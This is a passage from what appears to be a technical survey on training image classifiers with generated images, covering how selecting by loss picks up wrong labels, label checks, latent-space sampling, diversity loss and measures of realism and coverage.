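Prompts written by human experts without feedback account for 11.5 of the 14.2 points gained. APT's prompts add 2.7, and about a third of that depends on repeating the diagnosis as the generator improves. Concentrating on the weakest abilities was slightly worse than keeping some easier prompts in the mixture. The last two differences are each less than a point, and the scores include no measure of variation between runs.

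The evidence for targeting a model's own errors is more consistent. Zhang, Wei and colleagues trained each of four generators on the prompts APT had written for it and on those written for the other three. Every generator had its best average score with its own prompts. For Lens, the margin was 0.5 to 2.5 points.

The diagnosis covers only the kinds of errors that the test prompts can reveal. When GenEval's prompts, which test objects and their arrangement, replaced APT's own, Lens improved more on GenEval (0.887 against 0.859) but averaged 66.5 instead of 71.3. The average for another generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5, fell from 57.9 to 50.1. Its score on DPG, which tests how well images follow long prompts, dropped to 79.0, below its score of 83.7 before any of this training.

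## Realism and diversity of the generated examples

A search can only choose among the images that its generator can produce. Calling those images "realistic" can mean three separate things, that they look like photographs, that they match their labels, or that they show scenes that could occur where the model is used.

### Three tests for one image

An image can pass any two of these tests and fail the other, as three invented camera-trap images show:

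| Image labelled "giraffe" | Looks like a photograph | Shows a giraffe | Scene could occur at the waterhole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp picture of the waterhole with no animal | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sharp picture of a giraffe in a supermarket | Yes | Yes | No |
| Giraffe at the waterhole with a smooth, waxy coat | No | Yes | Yes |

The three failures do different kinds of harm. The empty waterhole adds a wrong label to the training set. The supermarket picture has the right label and may do no damage, but it uses training time on a scene the camera will never record. The waxy giraffe may lead the classifier to rely on a texture that real giraffes don't have.

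Generated images that look real to people can still be easy for a classifier to detect. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, used four current text-to-image models to recreate photographs of big cats and bears from detailed captions. Many of the results look photographic to a person, but a classifier built on V-JEPA, a network not trained on those photographs, could distinguish the generated images from the real ones almost perfectly.

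Whether a scene could occur depends partly on people's intentions. *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models* (Kotuliak, Schönborn and Dan, 2020) searches a logo-generating GAN for company logos that a traffic-sign detector mistakes for signs. The logos look natural, and "no sign" is the correct label for them. Such a logo is unlikely to appear beside a road by chance, but an attacker could print one and stick it on a car. These logos are therefore good examples for training a detector to resist attacks, though poor ones for ordinary driving.

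### Why high loss selects wrong labels

Suppose a generator mislabels 2% of its images, and the target model has a high loss on all of them because it correctly predicts what they show. Suppose the model also fails on 5% of the correctly labelled images. Of 10,000 images, 200 are mislabelled and 490 are real errors by the model. Keeping only the high-loss images leaves 690, of which 29% are mislabelled.

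Now suppose the model improves and fails on only 1% of the correctly labelled images. That leaves 98 real errors and the same 200 wrong labels, so 67% of the high-loss images are mislabelled. In general, if $m$ is the share of all images with wrong labels and $f$ is the model's failure rate on the rest, the share of wrong labels among the high-loss images is

$$\frac{m}{m+(1-m)f}$$

The generator hasn't changed, but the selected data has become much worse because the model has improved. To keep the share of mislabeled images in the selected data below 10% with a failure rate of 1%, the generator could mislabel no more than about one image in 900.

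This calculation applies when the generator makes images at random and a program then sorts them by loss. A gradient search can give worse results because it can also turn a correctly labelled image into a mislabelled one.

Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues (2023) found the same effect in *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-Guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search*, while looking for the generator's errors instead of the classifier's. They searched for images in which a group of image-recognition models could not find the object named in the prompt, and people then checked the results. In 40 searches with the original group, the generator was at fault only 32.5% of the time. In the other cases, the object was present but the recognition models missed it. Adding a classifier trained on outlines, which is harder to fool with textures, raised the generator's share of the errors to 77.5%.

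Liu and colleagues considered this an improvement. But if a closed loop had used the same group as its target model, the share of wrong labels in its new training data would have risen from about a third to more than three quarters.

In Qi and Wang's audit of a vision-language model, 37 of 100 sampled failures had a wrong label, so the 29% in the invented case seems plausible. The early stopping and uncertainty scores used in prompt searches reduce the number of wrong labels, but they don't measure how many remain.

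### Asking people what an image shows

The most direct check is to ask people. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, did this for a search of a GAN's latent space. Their generator was an AC-GAN, a class-conditional GAN that trains together with an auxiliary classifier, which predicts each image's label. To make a picture of class $y$ that the target model $f$ assigns to another class $t$, the search starts from a random code $z^0$ and minimises

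$$-\log f(t\,|\,G(z,y))+\frac{\lambda_1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\max\big(|z_i-z_i^0|-\epsilon,\,0\big)-\lambda_2\log c(y\,|\,G(z,y))$$

where $d$ is the length of the code and $c$ is the auxiliary classifier. The first term pushes the target model towards the wrong answer. The second charges a penalty when any number in the code moves more than $\epsilon$ from its starting value. The third keeps the auxiliary classifier's answer at $y$, on the assumption that the two classifiers make different mistakes. Song and colleagues used this last term for house numbers and faces but set $\lambda_2$ to zero for handwritten digits.

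Five online workers then labelled each image, with an "N/A" button for pictures that showed nothing recognisable, and the majority decided. On real MNIST digits, this vote matched the true label 99.6% of the time. Since the target model got every image in the test wrong, the share that kept its intended label was also the attack's success rate:

| Images | Target model | Kept the intended label |
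|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Certified against small pixel changes, first method | 86.6% |
| MNIST digits | Certified against small pixel changes, second method | 88.8% |
| MNIST digits | Adversarially trained | 85.2% |
| House numbers | Adversarially trained | 84.2% |
| Faces, male or female | Adversarially trained | 91.1% |

This is very successful as an attack, but if the images were used as training data, 9% to 16% of them would have the wrong label. The error rate also varies widely between classes, which a developer who checked only the overall rate would miss. Against the two certified classifiers, only 48.3% and 57.3% of the images made as a 1 kept that label, while most other digits were above 85%. This may be because a 1 has so little shape that a small extra stroke can turn it into something else.

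Song and colleagues chose digits and gender because these labels are less ambiguous than those of CIFAR-10, so the rates may be lower for ordinary photographs. All five workers agreed on only about half of the images, which the majority vote doesn't show. The 99.6% figure is for real digits, not random AC-GAN digits, so the remaining errors include both the GAN's own mistakes and those the search introduced.

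Generated digits that kept their label did not necessarily look real. Workers shown a digit generated by the search beside a real one picked out the generated digit 77% to 78% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They spotted digits altered by pixel attacks of similar strength more often, 88% to 93% of the time.

Song and colleagues also argue that when the label and the classifier disagree, the classifier is more likely to be wrong. A generator turns a few numbers into many pixels, while a classifier turns many pixels into a few scores. They take a random linear function with $m$ inputs and $n$ outputs, whose coefficients are independent and no larger than $K$. If each input changes by at most $\epsilon$, then with probability $1-\delta$ the average change in the outputs is at most

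$$\epsilon Km+4\epsilon K\sqrt{\frac{m\,(m\log 2+\log(1/\delta))}{n}}$$

This upper limit is low for a function with few inputs and many outputs, like the generator, and high for a classifier. They acknowledge that the assumptions are strong. A higher limit also doesn't prove that the classifier changes more. For the digit 1, the generator was at fault about as often as the classifier.

Another of their experiments suggests a check that takes less human work. They tested five other classifiers on the digits aimed at the adversarially trained network, using only those whose labels people had confirmed. Three of the classifiers got 93% to 95% right, and the two certified ones got 77% and 84%. A second classifier could therefore have confirmed most of the good images automatically, but the experiment doesn't show how many bad ones it would have rejected.

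Later checks of GAN images also gave widely varying results. Agreement was almost complete for Poursaeed and colleagues' photographs, but many digits in Dunn and colleagues' experiment were disputed. A developer therefore has to measure label preservation for each generator, search and class.

### Ordinary codes can give bad images

A common alternative to checking the images is to keep the latent code typical of the codes the generator trained on. Besnier and colleagues rescale the code to keep its length typical.

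Kotuliak and colleagues use a penalty instead. They calculate the mean $\hat\mu$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma$ of all the numbers in the code and add

$$\log\frac{1}{\hat\sigma}+\frac{\hat\sigma^2+\hat\mu^2}{2}-\frac12$$

to the search objective. The penalty is zero when the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, as for a typical draw from the standard bell curve, and it grows as the code departs from either. But it depends on only two summary figures. Shuffling the numbers in a code leaves the penalty unchanged and produces a completely different image.

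Liu and colleagues tested this safeguard on diffusion models. A diffusion model's latent code is the random noise it starts from, and their search changed each number in that noise by at most 1. The gradient nearly vanishes as it passes back through all the denoising steps, so they added a shortcut from the starting noise to a later step, used it only to compute the gradient, and removed it before generating the final image.

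A latent code counted as an outlier if it failed a statistical test for a normal distribution or had an unusual mean or variance. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, only 12.7% of the search's successful codes were outliers, compared with 75% for a standard gradient attack. Human judges confirmed that the generator was at fault in 80.7% of the cases the search found.

One kind of failure was a distorted image with no recognisable object. To test whether the latent codes that produced these images were isolated, Liu and colleagues widened a box around each code, one dimension at a time, until the codes inside became outliers or the images stopped failing. Every code that produced a distorted image lay in a connected region where any code gave a similar distortion, even with a different prompt.

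The other kind was a natural-looking background without the object, like the camera trap's empty waterhole. Such failures can also happen without a search. For five objects that the search had identified as fragile, including umbrellas and cars, random codes gave unrelated images 2.7% of the time with Stable Diffusion 2.1, 9.2% with version 1.5 and 50.5% with an older model, GLIDE. All three rates exceed the 2% in the invented case, although most objects should be less fragile than these five.

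Random sampling has some probability of landing in a connected region, as Liu and colleagues point out, but in a space with thousands of dimensions that probability can be tiny. Open-loop generation will therefore rarely reach a very small region, but a closed loop is much less protected because the gradient can lead straight there.

GANs also produce poor images from some latent codes. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring and Exploiting Hubness Priors for High-Quality GAN Latent Sampling*, drew 10,000 codes at random and counted how often each one was among the five nearest neighbours of another. Codes with counts of at least 50, ten times the average, almost always gave good images, while those with counts of 0 or 1 almost always gave poor ones, though all came from the same normal distribution. They suggest that the GAN trains more on codes in crowded areas. Searching only near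 such codes might give cleaner images but would leave out much of the latent space.

### Two ways to lose diversity

Generated training data can lack variety because of the generator or because of the search. In mode collapse, a GAN's generator produces only part of the range of real images. The discriminator judges whether images look real, so a generator can do fairly well by repeating a few convincing ones. If a GAN produces every giraffe side-on in full daylight, no latent code will give a giraffe at night. Searching the latent space more thoroughly can't fix this, and refreshing the dataset each epoch only samples more images from the same narrow range.

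A search can also collapse when the generator is working well. Gradient ascent from many different codes may end at the same peak of the loss, which fills the training set with slight variations of one failure. Song and colleagues penalize moving away from the starting code partly because the search might otherwise always find the same example of each class. The mixtures of viewpoints in GMVFool and the grid of collision types used by Seyam and colleagues have the same purpose.

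Comparing random images from the generator with those found by the search can show whether the search or the generator has collapsed. If the random images are varied but the searched images are not, the search has collapsed. If the random images are all alike too, the generator has collapsed. A reward for spreading out the codes helps only in the first case, because a collapsed generator maps all those codes to the same picture.

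### BigGAN images as a replacement for ImageNet

In 2019, BigGAN's images were approaching real photographs on standard quality measures. Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, tested whether BigGAN's images were good enough to train on. They replaced every ImageNet training photograph with an image of the same class from BigGAN-deep, a deeper version, then trained a ResNet-50 on the generated images and tested it on real photographs.

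In the full results, top-1 accuracy, which counts only the classifier's first choice, fell 30.4 points, from 73.1% to 42.7%, a relative fall of 41.6%. Top-5 accuracy, which accepts the right label anywhere among the first five choices, fell 25.6 points, from 91.5% to 65.9%, a relative fall of 27.9%. The paper is better known for the 27.9% figure, but its abstract gives it as the fall in top-1 accuracy. The survey *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) repeats the abstract's version.

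The standard measures missed the problem because of what they reward. The Inception Score uses a classifier trained on ImageNet and equals

$$\exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\Big)$$

where $p(y|x)$ is the classifier's answer for image $x$ and $p(y)$ is its average answer over all the images. The score is high when the classifier is confident about each image and the images are spread over many classes. It ignores variety within a class, so a thousand copies of one clear giraffe score as well as a thousand different giraffes.

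The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the features that such a classifier computes for real and generated images. If these have means $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$, the distance is

$$\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

and lower is better. The covariances do reflect variety, but only roughly.

Ravuri and Vinyals then varied BigGAN's truncation, which redraws any number in the latent code that lies too far from zero. A low setting gives clean but similar images:

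| Training images | Truncation setting | Inception Score | FID | Top-1 accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep | 0.2 | 339 | 20.8 | 5.1% |
| BigGAN-deep | 0.5 | 316 | 14.4 | 15.7% |
| BigGAN-deep | 1.0 | 215 | 7.4 | 39.1% |
| BigGAN-deep | 1.5 | 109 | 11.8 | 42.7% |
| BigGAN-deep | 2.0 | 50 | 28.7 | 41.0% |
| VQ-VAE-2 | – | 43 | 38.1 | 54.8% |
| Real photographs | – | 332 | 2.5 | 73.1% |

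The least varied images had a better Inception Score than real photographs but were almost useless for training. VQ-VAE-2, a type of VAE, had the worst scores in the table but produced the best generated training set, which fits the general tendency of VAEs to cover the data more fully than GANs do. The classifier trained on BigGAN's images got no real photographs right in four classes, including balloons and spatulas, but did slightly better on six others, including red foxes, than it did when trained on real data.

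The ranking changed when Ravuri and Vinyals added BigGAN images to the real training set instead of replacing it. Some of the least varied images then raised top-5 accuracy by about 0.2 points, while more varied ones lowered it. The real photographs already supplied variety, so the quality of each added image probably mattered more. Most closed-loop methods also add to real data, so they need diversity mainly in the failures they cover.

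### Training on generated images in 2025 and 2026

Generated images look much better than they did in 2019, but they still make weaker training sets than real photographs. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser et al., 2026) compared thirteen open text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025. For each model, a ResNet-50 was trained on 100,000 generated images of 200 ImageNet classes and tested on real photographs. When the prompt was only the class name, classifiers trained on images from newer models tended to be less accurate, even though those models followed prompts better.

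The same happened in object detection. A detector scored 20.2 in average precision when trained on real images, 11.9 with images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022), 6.5 with images from Flux-dev (2024) and 3.1 with images from Qwen-Image (2025).

Adamkiewicz and colleagues explain this by distinguishing the realism of single images from the realism of the whole set. A classifier trained on real photographs recognises the generated images fairly easily, so each one is a reasonable example of its class. A classifier trained on the generated images does much worse on real photographs, because the generated set covers only a narrow, attractive part of their range. For example, a newer model tends to produce similar, picturesque images each time it is given the prompt "giraffe".

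Detailed captions helped considerably, especially for the newer models. But each caption described a real training photograph, so this approach requires having those photographs already. The captions also did little for fine texture. Part of the texture loss comes from the autoencoder that compresses images inside a diffusion model, and no prompt can restore the detail lost there. Adamkiewicz and colleagues passed real photographs through the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and trained on the results. Accuracy fell from 73.0% to 70.5% on ordinary images, but from 51.6% to 37.6% on images filtered to keep only the finest detail.

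The study used only open models and no feedback from a target model. Searching over prompts could add some of the variety that a class name alone doesn't provide. Adamkiewicz and colleagues suggest using a classifier's signals to guide image generation, but they didn't test this.

Odunlami and colleagues show theoretically that a classifier trained on enough generated images will also do well on real ones if the generator covers every kind of image that occurs in use and produces none of them too rarely. There is no such guarantee if real images lie outside what the generator can produce. A sufficiently flexible classifier can then be nearly perfect on generated images and wrong on almost every real one, even when the two distributions are extremely close in Wasserstein distance.

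A classifier can be deliberately trained to do well on generated images and fail on real ones, by giving it generated images with correct labels and real images with inverted ones. In the most extreme case, such a classifier had an error rate of at most 0.5% on generated images and 99.25% on real ones. But among 90 network designs trained in the ordinary way on generated images alone, those that made fewer errors on generated test images also tended to make fewer on real ones. With images from Qwen-Image, the error on generated images accounted for up to 92% of the variation in the real error. Generated test images can therefore help to rank classifiers, but a developer still needs real ones to know how good the best classifier is.

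A guarantee returns if the classifier's score $f$ and the true log-odds $f^*$ of the label can't change too quickly. Each generated image $x$ that the classifier gets right then also covers the real images within a distance of

$$\min\left\{\frac{|f(x)|}{L_f},\;\frac{|f^*(x)|}{L^*}\right\}$$

where $L_f$ and $L^*$ are the greatest rates at which the two functions can change. The classifier's error exceeds the lowest possible error by no more than the share of real images that lie outside all these neighbourhoods. An image whose true label is uncertain has log-odds near zero, so it covers almost nothing. A set made up only of borderline images would therefore give a very weak guarantee, however hard those images were.

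The direction in which generated data deviates from the real data also matters. In a two-dimensional experiment, Odunlami and colleagues shifted the generated data away from the real data. Shifts along the boundary between the classes usually did limited harm, but shifts across it removed one class from the training data, and the error rose almost at once to the level of guessing.

### Measures of realism and diversity

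Several measures assess the quality of single images separately from the coverage of the whole set. Most first convert the images to features, then count one image as close to another if it lies within a neighbourhood defined by nearest neighbours.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Precision | Share of generated images that are close to the real images |
| Recall | Share of real images that are close to the generated images |
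| Density | How many generated images, on average, fall in the neighbourhoods of real ones |
| Coverage | Share of real images with at least one generated image in their neighbourhood |
| Entropy | How widely the search distribution spreads over the settings |
| Affinity | Accuracy of a model trained on unaltered data when tested on augmented images, compared with its accuracy on the originals |
| Diversity (of an augmentation) | Final training loss of a model that trains with the augmentation |

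Suppose 60% of the camera trap's photographs show daylight, 30% dusk and 10% night. A generator that produces only realistic daylight images has a precision of 100% and a recall of 60%. A search that returns only realistic night images has the same precision but a recall of 10%, even though those may be the images the classifier needs. In a closed loop, it therefore makes more sense to measure the recall of the whole training set, including the real photographs.

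None of the first four measures uses labels, so a perfect photograph of an empty waterhole counts as close to real images even if its label is "giraffe", unless the program compares each class separately. The results also depend on which real images are used for comparison. A generated night scene may be far from every training photograph because it is broken or because the training set lacks night scenes, and the only way to tell which is to compare it with photographs from the place of use.

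For a search distribution $p(s)$ over discrete settings, the entropy is $H=-\sum_s p(s)\log p(s)$, and $e^H$ can be read as the effective number of settings. If the search spreads evenly over eight ranges of camera angle, the effective number is 8. If it puts 90% of its probability on one range and divides the rest equally among the other seven, the number is about 1.7. Entropy can be computed without real images, but it measures the variety of the settings rather than of the generated images, and a collapsed generator can map a high-entropy set of latent codes to a single image.

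Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues (2020) designed the measures affinity and diversity for augmentation policies, and found that the best policies did well on both. Affinity measures how far an augmentation moves images from the data a model was trained on. Christensen and colleagues' limits on each operation work in much the same way.

Affinity and diversity are not easily applied to a closed loop. If the target model is used to measure affinity, the searched images score low because the search selected them for that model's mistakes, so a different model would have to be used. Diversity is measured as training loss, so a batch of mislabelled images can score as very diverse.

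### Narrow and wide search spaces

The size of the search space affects all these properties at once. A narrow space, such as small rotations, keeps nearly every label but contains few of the model's failures. A wide one, such as all the prompts of a diffusion model, contains many more failures and many more wrong labels. The earlier calculation can put invented numbers on this. Suppose that in the narrow space 0.1% of images have wrong labels and the model fails on 1% of the rest, while in the wide space the figures are 2% and 10%. Out of 10,000 images from each:

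| Search space | Mislabelled images | Correctly labelled failures | Share of high-loss images mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| Wide | 200 | 980 | 17% |
| Wide, after a label check | 20 | 882 | 2% |

The last row assumes a check that removes 90% of the mislabelled images and wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones. Without a check, the wide space gives nearly ten times as many useful failures as the narrower one, but a larger share of its images are mislabelled. With the check, it still gives more useful failures, and a smaller share of its images are mislabelled than in the narrower space. A developer who can check labels can therefore search more widely, while one who can't should limit the search to changes that are safe for the label in question.

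Large changes can also be safe. Yeo and colleagues let the whole background change but paste the original animal back in. Kotuliak and colleagues trained their generator only on logos, so the search can change shapes and colours freely with little risk of drawing a real traffic sign and making the "no sign" label wrong. This works well for collecting false alarms, but it can't supply new examples of the signs.

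An automatic check may remove the wrong images. A second classifier worked well on Song and colleagues' digits because most of the failures were specific to the network under attack, but Chegini and Feizi found that ImageNet classifiers of the same type shared most of their failures. If both classifiers fail to recognise giraffes at night, the check will reject correctly labelled night images as mislabelled, and the training set will lose the failures most common among current models. A person looking at a sample of the rejected images would notice this, and could also estimate how often generated images of each class no longer match their label.
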